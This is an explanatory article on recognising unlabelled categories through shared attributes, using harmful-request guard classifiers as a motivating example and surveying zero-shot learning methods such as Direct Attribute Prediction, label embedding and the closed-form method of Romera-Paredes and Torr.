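# Recognising unlabelled categories of a behaviour through attributes they share with labelled ones

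## The question, the terms and a small example

Machine classifiers usually learn from labelled examples, and for a broad kind of behaviour the labels rarely cover every form it can take. Suppose a company screens requests to its chatbot with a classifier trained on a few thousand requests that its staff have marked harmful or harmless. The harmful ones all concern fraud or violence. A user then asks the chatbot how to word a letter telling a neighbour that certain photographs will go online unless he pays. This is extortion, and the training data contained no example of it. But extortion shares attributes with the labelled categories, since fraud requests are also about getting money out of somebody and violence requests also involve threats. The question is whether this overlap is enough for the classifier to flag the request.

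This is a practical worry for guard classifiers (models that label the prompts or replies of a language model as safe or unsafe), because nobody can list in advance everything people will ask for. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that guardrails that do well on existing risks may fail when a new use of the model brings new constraints, rules or kinds of action. *Attribute-Centric Recognition for Cross-category Generalization* (Farhadi, Endres and Hoiem, 2010) gave an earlier example of the problem, an automated vehicle that has to treat a horse in the road as an animal and predict its movement, even if its training images contained no horse.

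### Terms, and an invented table

A behavioural concept is a broad class of conduct made up of several categories. "Harmful request", for example, includes fraud, violence and extortion. In image work, the categories are kinds of object, such as horse or zebra. A category is seen if the training data contains labelled examples of it, and unseen if it doesn't. An unseen category can still appear in unlabelled data. The web text used to train a modern language model contains plenty about extortion, even though the company's collection has no extortion request labelled as harmful.

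The boundaries between categories are partly a matter of convention. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a taxonomy of 11 harm categories with five subcategories each, in which financial fraud falls under "economic harm" while phishing and identity theft fall under "fraud and deception". These boundaries affect experiments with a held-out category, which researchers deliberately remove from training to stand in for an unseen one. Holding out "fraud and deception" still leaves a good deal of fraud in the training data, so a high score on that category is weaker evidence than it appears that unseen categories can be recognised.

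An attribute is a property that several categories can share. The table below lists four attributes for four categories of harmful request, using invented numbers.

| Category | Labelled examples? | Seeks money | Deceives someone | Threatens or injures someone | Asks for instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Violence | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Extortion | no | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
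| Copyright violation | no | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The four numbers in a row are the category's signature, and the stacked signatures form the class-attribute matrix. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues, 2022) defines the entry in row *j* and column *i* as the probability that an item in category *j* has attribute *i*. So 90% of the imaginary extortion requests seek money. Some work uses yes-or-no entries instead, and *Simple and effective localized attribute representations for zero-shot learning* (2020) allows both.

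### Naming the category, or recognising the concept

When the extortion letter arrives, we might want the classifier to name its specific category, extortion, or to recognise that it belongs to the broad concept, harmful. Discussions of the subject often confuse these two tasks.

The system names the letter's category by comparing its attributes with each row of the table. Suppose four detectors, one for each attribute, process the letter and return "yes" for money, "no" for deceit, "yes" for threat and "yes" for instructions. We can write this as 1, 0, 1, 1 and add up the differences from each row. For extortion the sum is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9. It is 1.4 for violence, 2.2 for fraud and 2.8 for copyright violation. Extortion is the nearest row, so the system finds the right name without any labelled examples of extortion. This is zero-shot learning, which means recognising categories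 that have no labelled examples by using descriptions of them. In image recognition, the method of predicting attributes first and then the category goes back to *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009). *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the classic test, in which only unseen categories can be the answer, from generalized zero-shot learning, in which seen and unseen categories compete. The example here is generalized because the seen categories, fraud and violence, were also possible answers.

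This works only because there is a row for extortion. Without it, the nearest row is violence, and the name is wrong. Wah and Belongie (2013), in *Attribute-Based Detection of Unfamiliar Classes with Humans in the Loop*, likewise separate classes that have a description but no pictures from classes that have neither. In their example, a recogniser for North American birds can name an Indigo Bunting without having any pictures of one, provided that its database lists the blue belly and black legs. A kiwi has neither pictures nor an entry, so they call it unfamiliar, and the system can only report that the bird matches nothing on its list.

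Without a row for extortion, the system cannot name the letter's category, but it can still class the letter as harmful by filing it under violence. Nearness to a harmful row is a poor test of harm, though, because the table has no harmless rows for comparison. A freelancer who asks how to word a reminder about an unpaid invoice gets the values 1, 0, 0, 1, which lie 1.4 from the fraud row, the same distance as the extortion letter from the violence row. A classifier that learns the concept of harm directly also trains on harmless requests, including reminders about invoices. By comparing harmful and harmless requests, it can learn to give threats and deceit a large weight, money a small one and requests for instructions none. It then classes the letter as harmful because of its threat, without needing a description of extortion.

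Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, posed this second task for images, asking whether a model recognises Dalmatians as dogs if the only dogs in its training data were poodles and terriers. They distinguished this from zero-shot learning because the classes stay the same and only the kinds inside them change. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did the equivalent for harmful prompts by removing four topics from the training data while keeping the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

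Noticing that a harmful item belongs to no category on the list is a third ability, somewhere between the two tasks. *ProGuard* (2025) tested it by removing half the categories of a harm taxonomy at random. Models then had to decide whether a piece of unsafe content fell inside or outside the remaining categories, and to propose a category name if it fell outside. Most models struggled with the first part, although two fairly small models trained for the purpose came close to commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5-Flash at proposing names. So noticing that a harm is new seems to be hard even when the content is clearly harmful.

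### How the results are scored

Four measures recur in this literature. Suppose the classifier flags 60 of the 100 extortion requests in a test and 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

- Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly, here 915 out of 1,000, or 91.5%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful, here 57%) and recall (the share of harmful items that it flags, here 60%), which gives about 0.59.
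- AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold for flagging moves, equals the chance that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random harmless one: 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking.

Accuracy can make a poor classifier look good in this example, since one that flagged nothing would score 90%. F1 can also mislead if the test contains only harmful items, because every flag is then correct, precision is always 1, and F1 doesn't measure false alarms. A classifier that catches half the items in such a test gets 0.67. AUC does not depend on how common the harmful items are, which is why Wah and Belongie chose it. Their method scored 0.652 at telling unfamiliar birds from familiar ones in a set of 20 bird families, which is somewhat better than guessing.

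### Where the attributes come from

In the worked example, people chose the attributes and filled in the table. This is the most transparent arrangement, and it works for either task. Farhadi and colleagues used explicit attributes to recognise the broad concepts "animal" and "vehicle". Using 19 kinds of animal and vehicle, they trained detectors for parts, such as legs and wheels, and for groups, such as four-legged animals. The test images also contained nine unfamiliar kinds. At the same false positive rate, the group detectors' recall on the unfamiliar kinds was about 60% of their recall on the familiar ones. The whole system found twice as many of the unfamiliar objects as a baseline built from detectors for single kinds.

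Tables are expensive to annotate, though, and Xian and colleagues note that this pushed many researchers towards other sources of information, including written descriptions. A sentence such as "obtaining money by threatening to reveal something" gives the information in two of the table's columns, but nobody has to define the columns first. The text may describe a category, or it may be a policy that states what counts as a violation. The classifier receives the policy along with the item it has to judge.

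In the remaining case, nobody supplies attributes. The model is trained on items and their labels, and any properties it uses are learned from them. *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) is a halfway case. It used 64 named attributes and added 1,000 unnamed ones, each a learned split of the form "dogs have it but sheep do not".

Learned features can't be looked up to see what the seen and unseen categories have in common, so Santurkar and colleagues tested for it indirectly. They grouped the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into broad classes, and randomly divided the kinds within each between training and test. Accuracy on the new kinds fell by more than 30% in most cases, while people who did a simplified version of the task lost very little accuracy. The researchers then retrained only the last layer of each network,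 which turns features into an answer, on examples of the new kinds. Accuracy rose a good deal, though not to the level of a network trained on those kinds from the start. So the networks already had some of the features needed for the new kinds, but the last layer had weighted them to suit the old ones. The networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the size of the drop is out of date, but the finding that a model can have the right features and still fail to use them is more durable.

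### What has to hold for transfer

Whichever way the attributes come in, three things have to be true before learning about fraud and violence can help with extortion:

1. The attributes are detectable in the new category, and not only in the old ones.
2. They separate the concept from its opposite.
3. The seen and the unseen categories share them.

An attribute detector that works on the labelled categories may fail on a new one. In their 2009 paper, Farhadi and colleagues describe a wheel detector trained on cars, motorbikes, buses and trains. All the wheels in such images have metal around them, so the detector may learn "metallic" instead of "wheel" and then fail on a wooden carriage. "Wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 in the training images and only 0.17 in a second set with different objects, but the outputs of the two detectors still correlated at 0.56 on that second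 set. Farhadi and colleagues reduced this to 0.28 by keeping only the features that distinguish cars with visible wheels from cars without them, buses with visible wheels from buses without them, and so on. A feature like "metallic", which predicts the label in the training data without being part of the concept, is a shortcut. A threat detector trained on violence requests might likewise respond to weapons and injuries, and miss a threat to publish photographs. Mazzetto and colleagues point out that this kind of error cannot be bounded without strong assumptions, because there are no labelled examples of the unseen category to measure it with.

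Even with perfect detectors, the attributes must also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. "Asks for instructions" is easy to detect in any category but doesn't indicate harm, since people who want a recipe ask for instructions too. The word "kill" is more closely associated with harm, but it also appears in harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Islam and Surdeanu cite this example from a benchmark built to catch the mistake of treating such requests as harmful. To name a category, the attributes must also distinguish the categories from one another. Cats and dogs could share every named attribute on the 2009 list, and a simple classifier that received the human annotators' attribute labels still told the twenty object categories apart with only 74% accuracy. If the matrix fits two categories equally well, a better algorithm cannot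 help, and Mazzetto and colleagues work out how much error this makes unavoidable.

The method also depends on the seen and unseen categories sharing attributes. According to Mazzetto and colleagues, Romera-Paredes and Torr showed in 2015 that the error can be arbitrarily large in the worst case if the signatures of the seen categories are orthogonal to those of the unseen ones. For a table of frequencies, orthogonal means that no attribute occurs in both a seen and an unseen category. The copyright row in the invented table comes close to this. Someone who asks for the full text of a recent novel usually seeks no money, deceives nobody and threatens nobody, and the table has no column for the actual problem, which is that the text belongs to somebody else. A classifier that had learned to detect deceit and threats from examples of fraud and violence would probably not flag the request.

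Adding a column for "takes what belongs to someone else" would make copyright violation less isolated, because fraud does that too. Whether two categories share attributes therefore depends a good deal on which attributes the table includes. When a model has learned its own features, there is no list to check, and almost the only way to find out is to leave a category out of the labelled data and test whether the model recognises it.

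## Predicting attributes first: Animals with Attributes, 2009

In an early test of this kind, Lampert and colleagues trained a system on labelled pictures of 40 kinds of animal. The system then had to name ten other kinds, for which it had no labelled pictures, only a table describing them. Computer vision researchers had hardly studied this problem, even though, as Lampert and colleagues pointed out in 2009, the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and labelled collections existed for very few.

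For the test, Lampert and colleagues assembled a new dataset, Animals with Attributes, with 30,475 images of 50 animals and at least 92 images of each. The attribute table came from a 1991 article by Osherson and colleagues in *Cognitive Science* and a 2006 paper by Kemp and colleagues, according to *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the page where the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) distributes the data. The table contains a number for how strongly people associate each animal with each of 85 attributes. These cover colour, shape and organs, but also habits and geography. Nobody had picked them to make photographs easy to classify, and some aren't visible in a photograph.

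Lampert and colleagues wanted to add new animals with as little human effort as possible, and they preferred common knowledge to expertise. So the table describes each animal once, and the description applies to every picture of it. This saves effort, but it makes the training labels inexact. A close-up of a horse's head still counts as an example of "four-legged".

Later papers kept the division into 40 seen and 10 unseen animals. *Zero-Shot Object Recognition System based on Topic Model* (2014) used it, with the giant panda and the humpback whale among the unseen ten. Only those ten were possible answers, so this was the classic test rather than the harder generalized one. Random guessing would score 10%.

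### Direct Attribute Prediction

The first of the paper's two methods, Direct Attribute Prediction, trains a separate detector for each of the 85 attributes. The detector for stripes learns to distinguish pictures of the seen animals that the table lists as striped from pictures of the other seen animals. For a new picture, it returns a probability that the animal has stripes. A formula then combines the 85 probabilities into one score for each unseen animal.

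Write *x* for the picture, *z* for a candidate animal and *a*(*z*) for its signature, with *a*ₘ(*z*) for the value of attribute *m*. The method reduces every value to yes or no. The formula then takes four steps:

1. Treat the attributes as independent of one another given the picture. The probability of a whole set of values is then the product of the detectors' separate probabilities: p(*a* | *x*) = ∏ₘ p(*a*ₘ | *x*).
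2. Assume that every animal of kind *z* has exactly the signature *a*(*z*). Any other set of values rules *z* out. For the matching set, Bayes' rule gives p(*z* | *a*(*z*)) = p(*z*) / p(*a*(*z*)).
3. Multiply the two: p(*z* | *x*) = p(*z*) / p(*a*(*z*)) × ∏ₘ p(*a*ₘ(*z*) | *x*).
4. Take all candidates to be equally likely in advance, so that p(*z*) drops out. Treat the attributes as independent here too, so that p(*a*(*z*)) becomes a product of p(*a*ₘ(*z*)), and estimate each of these from how common the value is in the training data.

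What remains is

score(*z*) = ∏ₘ p(*a*ₘ(*z*) | *x*) / p(*a*ₘ(*z*)),

and the system answers with the animal that scores highest.

The division matters when an attribute is rare. Suppose one seen animal in ten has stripes and the detector returns 0.3 for a new picture. Stripes are less likely than not, but three times as likely as usual. A striped candidate gets a factor of 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 and a plain one gets 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78, so the result favours the striped animal.

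Suppose the detectors return 0.8 for "striped", 0.6 for "four-legged" and 0.1 for "lives in water" on a picture, and the candidates are zebra, whale and tiger. Where a candidate's signature has a "no", the factor is one minus the detector's value. If each attribute occurs in half the animals, the denominators are the same for every candidate and can be left out.

| Candidate | Striped | Four-legged | Lives in water | Product |
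|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes, 0.8 | yes, 0.6 | no, 0.9 | 0.432 |
| Whale | no, 0.2 | no, 0.4 | yes, 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Tiger | yes, 0.8 | yes, 0.6 | no, 0.9 | 0.432 |

The zebra's score is 54 times the whale's, even though the detector for legs returned a value close to 0.5. But the tiger has the same signature as the zebra, so no improvement in the three detectors could separate them. The table needs another column, such as "eats meat". If the detector for this attribute returns 0.3, the zebra's score becomes 0.432 × 0.7 = 0.302 and the tiger's becomes 0.432 × 0.3 = 0.130, so the system answers "zebra".

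That answer now depends entirely on the fourth detector. A photograph of a standing animal doesn't show its diet, so the detector has to rely on whatever went along with eating meat among the seen animals, perhaps claws or a background without grass. If it had returned 0.6, the tiger would have won by 0.259 to 0.173. In the real table, all 50 animals have different signatures, so exact ties don't occur, but two similar animals may differ in only a few columns, and those columns may not describe visible attributes.

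### Indirect Attribute Prediction

The second method has no attribute detectors. It trains one ordinary classifier on the 40 seen animals, and for a new picture this classifier returns a probability for each of them: so much for horse, so much for dolphin. As *Learning Attributes Equals Multi-Source Domain Generalization* (2016) summarises it, the method maps the picture to the seen classes first and then predicts the attributes from those. The probability that the animal has stripes is the total probability of the striped seen animals:

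p(*a*ₘ | *x*) = Σ p(*k* | *x*), summed over the seen animals *k* whose signature has the value *a*ₘ.

These probabilities then go into the same product as before. Adding an attribute to the table requires training another detector in the direct method, but no new training in the indirect method. With either method, adding an animal takes one new row in the table and no training, provided that the existing attributes describe it.

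### Why the scores differed

Lampert and colleagues reported in 2009 that the direct method named 40.5% of the pictures correctly and the indirect method 27.8%. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled pictures reached 65.9%. Using the attribute table alone, the direct method therefore closed a little over half of the gap between guessing and the ordinary classifier, and the indirect method closed about a third. The accuracies are averaged over the animals so that those with many pictures don't dominate.

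The indirect method is limited because its attribute values are always a weighted average of the signatures of seen animals. Suppose the seen animals are horse, skunk and dolphin, and the picture shows a zebra. A zebra is shaped like a horse, so the classifier might return 0.9 for horse and 0.05 for each of the others. Only the skunk has stripes, so "striped" gets 0.05, while "four-legged" gets 0.95 and "lives in water" gets 0.05. If deer is also a candidate, and its signature is four-legged and nothing else, it scores 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, while zebra scores 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045. The method therefore chooses deer even though the stripes are visible, because the classifier gave most of its weight to horse, which has no stripes. A separate stripe detector might have picked them up.

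The direct method only partly avoids this, because its detectors also learn from whole animals and can pick up shortcuts, such as detecting small, furry bodies instead of stripes. *Learning Attributes Equals Multi-Source Domain Generalization* treated each seen category as a separate source of data, so that its detectors would learn what the categories have in common. On the unseen animals, its detectors outperformed the direct method's for 71 of the 85 attributes.

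The gap between the two methods varied in later tests. *Zero-Shot Object Recognition System based on Topic Model* reports 41.4% for the direct method and 42.2% for the indirect one with the same 40 and 10 animals, and the 2016 paper reports almost the same figures, 41.2% and 42.2%. In a later re-test that ISTA lists for the original division, the direct method led again, by 57.1% to 48.1%. The indirect method's handicap is real, but its size seems to depend a good deal on how the seen-animal classifier is built and trained. A classifier that gives 0.5 to horse and 0.3 to skunk passes on much more evidence of stripes than one that gives nearly all the probability to horse. The 13-point gap in 2009 is therefore weak evidence about which order of steps is better in general.

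The figures support the conclusion that attributes learned on some animals carried over to others well enough for the system to do far better than guessing, whichever way it predicted the attributes. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2013) repeated the experiment on two further datasets in *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories* and reached the same conclusion.

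### The independence assumption

Both methods multiply the attribute probabilities as if the attributes were independent, but they are correlated. For example, an animal that lives in water usually swims, and often has flippers, no fur and no legs. *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) calls the independence assumption "generally incorrect", and Mazzetto and colleagues call it unrealistic.

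Suppose the zebra in the earlier zebra and whale example is standing in a river. The detectors still return 0.8 for "striped" and 0.6 for "four-legged", but the water raises "lives in water" to 0.8. The zebra still wins, with a score of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096 against 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.064 for the whale. If the system also uses the attribute "swims", that detector responds to the same water and returns 0.8 too. The zebra's score drops to 0.019 and the whale's only to 0.051, so the system predicts "whale". The second detector added no information, but the formula counted the evidence from the river twice. With 85 attributes, many of them related, this can happen several times in one picture.

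The 40 seen animals are too few to learn how the attributes go together, because 85 yes-or-no attributes allow about 4 × 10²⁵ different signatures and the seen animals supply only 40 of them. Assuming independence replaces the joint probabilities with 85 separate ones, which 40 animals are enough to estimate at least roughly. It also allows each detector to be trained separately.

Some evidence suggests that fewer attributes can work better. *Improving Generalization via Attribute Selection on Out-of-the-box Data* (2019) ran the direct method on only about 20 selected attributes, and accuracy on dolphins rose from 1.6% to 72.7%. Part of that gain may well come from counting the same evidence fewer times, but discarding attributes also removes those that no detector could recognise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

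*Label-Embedding for Image Classification* lists several attempts to restore the correlations. Its own approach belongs to a different group of methods, covered in the next section, which train the attributes and classes together in one model.

### Others at work on the problem in 2008 and 2009

Several groups arrived at similar ideas within about two years. Chang and colleagues (2008) introduced dataless classification for text. They represented both a document and the name of each topic through related Wikipedia articles, then chose the topic closest to the document, so the topic's name took the place of a signature. Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Zero-data Learning of New Tasks*, predicted classes of digits that they had left out of the training set. Farhadi and colleagues, whose wheel detector also responded to metal, selected features so that their attributes would carry over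 to new categories.

Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues generalised the two-stage idea in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, also from 2009. They compared it to speech recognition, where a system can recognise a word it has no recordings of by detecting phonemes and looking up which word they form. "Semantic output code" is another term for a signature. The classifier is H(*x*) = L(S(*x*)), where S predicts the code from the input and L finds the best match in a list of codes. The list can cover many more categories than the training data.

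They also proved what they believed to be the first formal guarantee that such a classifier can recognise a category left out of training. Suppose S gets a few of the features wrong. L still finds the right category as long as no other category's code is closer to the prediction than the true one. So the number of mistakes that the system can afford depends on how crowded the codes are. If R(*d*) is the share of codes within distance *d* of the prediction, the chance that at least one of *n* codes lies that close is

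G(*d*) = 1 − (1 − R(*d*))ⁿ.

Palatucci and colleagues define τ as the largest distance at which G stays below a chosen risk. For 50 animals and a risk of 5%, no more than about 0.1% of codes may lie within τ. There is room for many mistakes when an animal has no close relatives in the table, but almost none when it has a near-twin, as the zebra has in the tiger.

The rest of the proof asks how much training data keeps the mistakes below τ. With *p* features, *d* input measurements and a chance δ that any one detector falls short, each detector needs at least

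(*p* / τ) × [4 log(2/δ) + 8(*d* + 1) log(13*p* / τ)]

labelled examples. The numbers get large quickly. For 218 features, 500 measurements, 20 tolerable mistakes and δ = 0.0001, the formula asks for more than 200,000 examples. The overall guarantee is then only a little better than even, because the proof sets each detector's error rate so that the average number of mistakes is exactly the number allowed, and the system stays within that limit only about 56% of the time. These are sufficient conditions, and a real system can do well with far less, but nobody could have used them to certify a classifier in practice.

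The assumptions are a bigger problem than the numbers. The proof requires that every category has its own code, that all features are yes-or-no, that a linear classifier can learn each one, and that the detectors learn independently. It also assumes that a detector's error rate in training will hold for the new category. But the learning theory behind the formula only covers new examples drawn from the same source as the training examples, and pictures of an animal that was absent from training come from a different source. The theorem does establish that if the detectors work as well on a new category as they did in training, the right name follows with a known probability. Palatucci and colleagues left that condition to be tested by experiment.

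In their experiment, nine people had their brains scanned while they looked at 60 words with line drawings, such as "bear" and "truck", and thought about each object. The codes came from online workers, who answered 218 questions about each word ("is it manmade?", "can you hold it?") on a scale from 1 to 5. These features were graded rather than yes-or-no, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to this system. The researchers trained the system on 58 words and had it match scans of the remaining two to the two words. It was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they kept the scans and learning method the same but replaced the workers' answers with counts of which common words appear near each noun on the web, accuracy fell to 69.7%.

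The harder tests left out one word and offered many candidates. Against 940 other nouns, the system using the workers' answers ranked the correct word first in 26 of 540 attempts, when guessing would give less than one. Many of the misses were close, such as "jeep" for a scan of "truck". The system did worse when the only other candidates were the 59 training words, ranking the correct word first in 12 of 540 attempts, when guessing would give 9. Palatucci and colleagues attributed this weak result to a bias towards feature values like those of the training words. Every wrong answer on the short list was a training word, while the great majority of those on the long list were, like the correct word, absent from training. The ten-animal test of Lampert and colleagues could not have revealed such a bias, because none of the possible answers was an animal seen in training.

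## Training attributes and classes in one model, 2013 to 2015

Direct Attribute Prediction trains each of its detectors to predict one attribute, and combines them only when it has to name an animal. *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* argues that detectors trained this way can be as good as possible at predicting attributes without being good at telling classes apart. In the zebra and tiger example, both animals were striped and four-legged, so the answer depended on the detector for "eats meat". Training treated an error about legs the same as an error about diet, even though only the error about diet could make the system choose the wrong animal.

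Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2013), in *Label-Embedding for Attribute-Based Classification*, proposed training all the detectors together to rank the right class above the wrong ones. Most of the results below come from the longer version of that paper, *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*.

### Label embedding

The method gives every class a score for every picture:

score = *x*ᵀ*Vs*

Here *x* is the list of measurements that describes the picture, *s* is the signature of the class, and *V* is a table of weights with one row per measurement and one column per attribute. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. The system picks the class with the highest score. The method is called "label embedding" because it uses each class's signature as that class's position in the space of attribute values.

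The first half of the product, *x*ᵀ*V*, is a list of attribute scores, so each column of *V* still works as an attribute detector. Suppose the extortion letter scores 0.8 for money, −0.4 for deceit, 0.7 for threat and 0.1 for instructions. Multiplying these by the extortion row of the invented table (0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.6) gives a total of 1.29. Violence gets 0.74, fraud 0.50 and copyright violation 0.13, so the model classifies the letter as extortion. Rows with large numbers tend to get higher totals, so Akata and colleagues scaled all signatures to the same length. Extortion still scores highest here after scaling. In their tests with the larger set of picture measurements, scaling raised accuracy on animals from 44.9% to 48.5%.

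The difference from the older method is in how *V* gets its values. Training takes one labelled picture at a time and draws wrong classes at random until one scores higher than the right class, or less than 1 below it. It then changes *V* by a multiple of

*x* (*s*_right − *s*_wrong)ᵀ.

Suppose the item is a fraud request and the wrong class is violence. The difference between their rows is 0.8 for money, 0.8 for deceit, −0.8 for threat and 0 for instructions. Training therefore makes the money and deceit detectors respond more strongly to this kind of request and the threat detector less strongly. The instructions detector doesn't change, because both classes have the same value for instructions. The penalty for the right class dropping one place in the ranking is largest at the top and shrinks further down.

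Akata and colleagues compared this method with their own version of Direct Attribute Prediction on the ten unseen animals and on 50 unseen bird species. For the birds, they trained on 150 other species and used 312 attributes.

| | Direct Attribute Prediction | Label embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Animals named correctly | 41.0% | 48.5% |
| Animal attributes, mean AUC | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| Birds named correctly | 12.3% | 26.9% |
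| Bird attributes, mean AUC | 0.648 | 0.594 |

The bird results are good evidence of the fault. Label embedding was clearly worse at predicting the birds' attributes, but it correctly named more than twice as many birds.

Part of label embedding's advantage came from its graded signatures, since Direct Attribute Prediction reduces every value to yes or no. When Akata and colleagues gave label embedding yes-or-no signatures too, it scored 44.6% on animals and 22.3% on birds. The graded values therefore accounted for about half of the advantage on animals and a third of that on birds. A cleaner test kept the graded signatures and changed only the training objective. Ridge regression, which fits the attribute values, reached 44.5% on animals and 21.6% on birds, while the ranking method reached 48.5% and 26.3%. In this comparison, training for the final task improved accuracy by four to five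 points.

Any list of numbers can serve as a signature in the formula. Signatures based on an animal's position in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, gave 40.4%, less than the attribute table but far better than guessing. When every class had plenty of labelled pictures, the content of the signatures hardly mattered. In a test on all 50 animals, with about half of the pictures used for training, signatures of 2,500 random numbers did slightly better than the attributes, at 56.1% against 52.5%. Random signatures are no use for an unseen class because they don't connect it to the seen ones.

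### The closed-form method

Training by small corrections is slow. *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning* (Romera-Paredes and Torr, 2015) uses the same score but computes *V* in one step.

They describe the model as a network with two linear layers. The first layer, *V*, turns measurements into attribute scores. The second turns attribute scores into class scores and needs no training, because it is the attribute table. Let *X* hold the measurements of all training items, one item per column, and let *S* hold the signatures of the seen classes, one class per column. The product *X*ᵀ*VS* contains the score of every training item for every seen class. A matrix *Y* of the same size contains the targets, +1 where the item belongs to the class and −1 where it doesn't.

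The loss is the sum of the squared differences between scores and targets, ‖*X*ᵀ*VS* − *Y*‖². To this Romera-Paredes and Torr add a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the weights from fitting the training data too closely. It has three parts:

- γ‖*VS*‖² limits the weights that each class ends up with. If one class had much larger weights than another, their scores would not be comparable, and an unbalanced training set makes this more likely.
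- λ‖*X*ᵀ*V*‖² limits the attribute scores of the training items, so that the result depends less on how those particular items happen to be distributed.
- β‖*V*‖² is ordinary weight decay, which keeps all the weights small.

The best *V* is the one at which the slope of the whole expression is zero:

*XX*ᵀ*VSS*ᵀ + γ*VSS*ᵀ + λ*XX*ᵀ*V* + β*V* = *XYS*ᵀ

If β equals γλ, the left side factorises into (*XX*ᵀ + γ*I*) *V* (*SS*ᵀ + λ*I*), where *I* is the identity matrix. Dividing out the two brackets leaves

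*V* = (*XX*ᵀ + γ*I*)⁻¹ *XYS*ᵀ (*SS*ᵀ + λ*I*)⁻¹.

The middle part, *XYS*ᵀ, adds up how strongly each measurement goes with each attribute in the training data. The left bracket corrects for overlapping measurements, and the right bracket corrects for overlapping attributes. If two attributes always occur together in the seen animals, the formula divides the weight between them instead of giving each the full amount. This is relevant to the zebra in the river, where the same evidence counted twice, once for "lives in water" and once for "swims".

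To recognise new classes, the system replaces the columns of *S* with the new signatures and computes *x*ᵀ*Vs* for each signature *s*. *V* stays the same, so training does not require the new signatures, an advantage over a method Jayaraman and Grauman published in 2014, which did require them.

### How well it worked

Romera-Paredes and Torr first tested their closed-form method on artificial data. They drew signatures of 100 yes-or-no attributes by coin toss and converted noisy copies of each signature into ten measurements, so that the attributes became correlated, as real ones are. They then tested both their method and Direct Attribute Prediction on 100 new classes. Their method did better with 100 training classes than Direct Attribute Prediction did with 500, and it stopped improving at about 200 training classes. In a second experiment, they overwrote between 5 and 45 of the attributes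 in the table with random values, and their method handled the useless columns better. The artificial data suited their method, however, because a linear formula had produced the measurements from the attributes.

The real data came from three collections. The scores for scenes and objects in the last column are the published scores that Xian and colleagues list.

| Collection | Seen / unseen classes | Attributes | Direct Attribute Prediction | Closed-form method |
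|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 40 / 10 | 85 | 40.5% | 49.3% |
| Scenes | 707 / 10 | 102 | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| Objects | 20 / 12 | 65 | 18.1% | 15.1% |

Romera-Paredes and Torr suspected that the method failed on the objects because 20 classes were too few for 65 attributes. Each object picture had its own attribute labels, so they tested this by treating each training picture's labels as the signature of a separate class. Accuracy rose to 27.3%. This supports their explanation, although the method did well on the animals, which also had fewer classes than attributes. A shortage of classes matters for harm because a taxonomy may contain a dozen categories, while the number of properties someone might list has no obvious limit.

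They also compared their closed-form method with label embedding on pictures of animals. With 500 training pictures the two were nearly level, at 33.1% and 32.3%. With 2,000, their method scored 44.8% to label embedding's 40.2%, and it took about four seconds rather than more than 11 hours.

This is consistent with the finding of Akata and colleagues that a squared error does worse than ranking, because ridge regression measures the squared error on the attributes, while Romera-Paredes and Torr measure it on the classes. Their method and ranking therefore both avoid the original fault. The regulariser also helped. Using all the training pictures, accuracy was 50.4% with the full regulariser and 45.0% with weight decay alone.

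### Zero-shot learning as domain adaptation

These experiments show that transfer to new classes happens, but not when to expect it. Romera-Paredes and Torr approached that question by treating zero-shot learning as domain adaptation, which already had a theory. In domain adaptation, a classifier trains on items from one source and has to label items from another, while the rule that decides the right label stays the same. For example, a spam filter might train on office mail and then be used on private mail.

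The conversion takes three steps:

1. Multiply every measurement in *x* by every entry in *s* and write the products in one long list. The score *x*ᵀ*Vs* is then a weighted sum of this list, and the weights are the entries of *V*.
2. Treat each list as one item with a yes-or-no label: does this *x* belong to the class with this *s*? The many-class problem has become a single linear classifier.
3. Compare the lists in training with those at test time. Even if the pictures come from the same source, the signatures have changed, so the lists come from a different distribution.

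A theorem by Blitzer and colleagues from 2008 then limits the error on the new classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every linear classifier *h* satisfies

error_new(*h*) ≤ error_train(*h*) + 4√[(2*D* log 2*m* + log(4/δ)) / *m*] + ½ distance + *e*.

The square-root term accounts for chance variation in the training sample. It shrinks as the number of training lists *m* grows, and it increases with *D*, the number of weights plus one. The term *e* is the combined error of the best single linear classifier on the old and new lists. If no linear classifier works well on both, *e* is large and the bound is of little use.

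The distance uses linear classifiers to measure how much the old and new lists differ. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some share of the old lists and some share of the new lists. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two shares for any pair of classifiers, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

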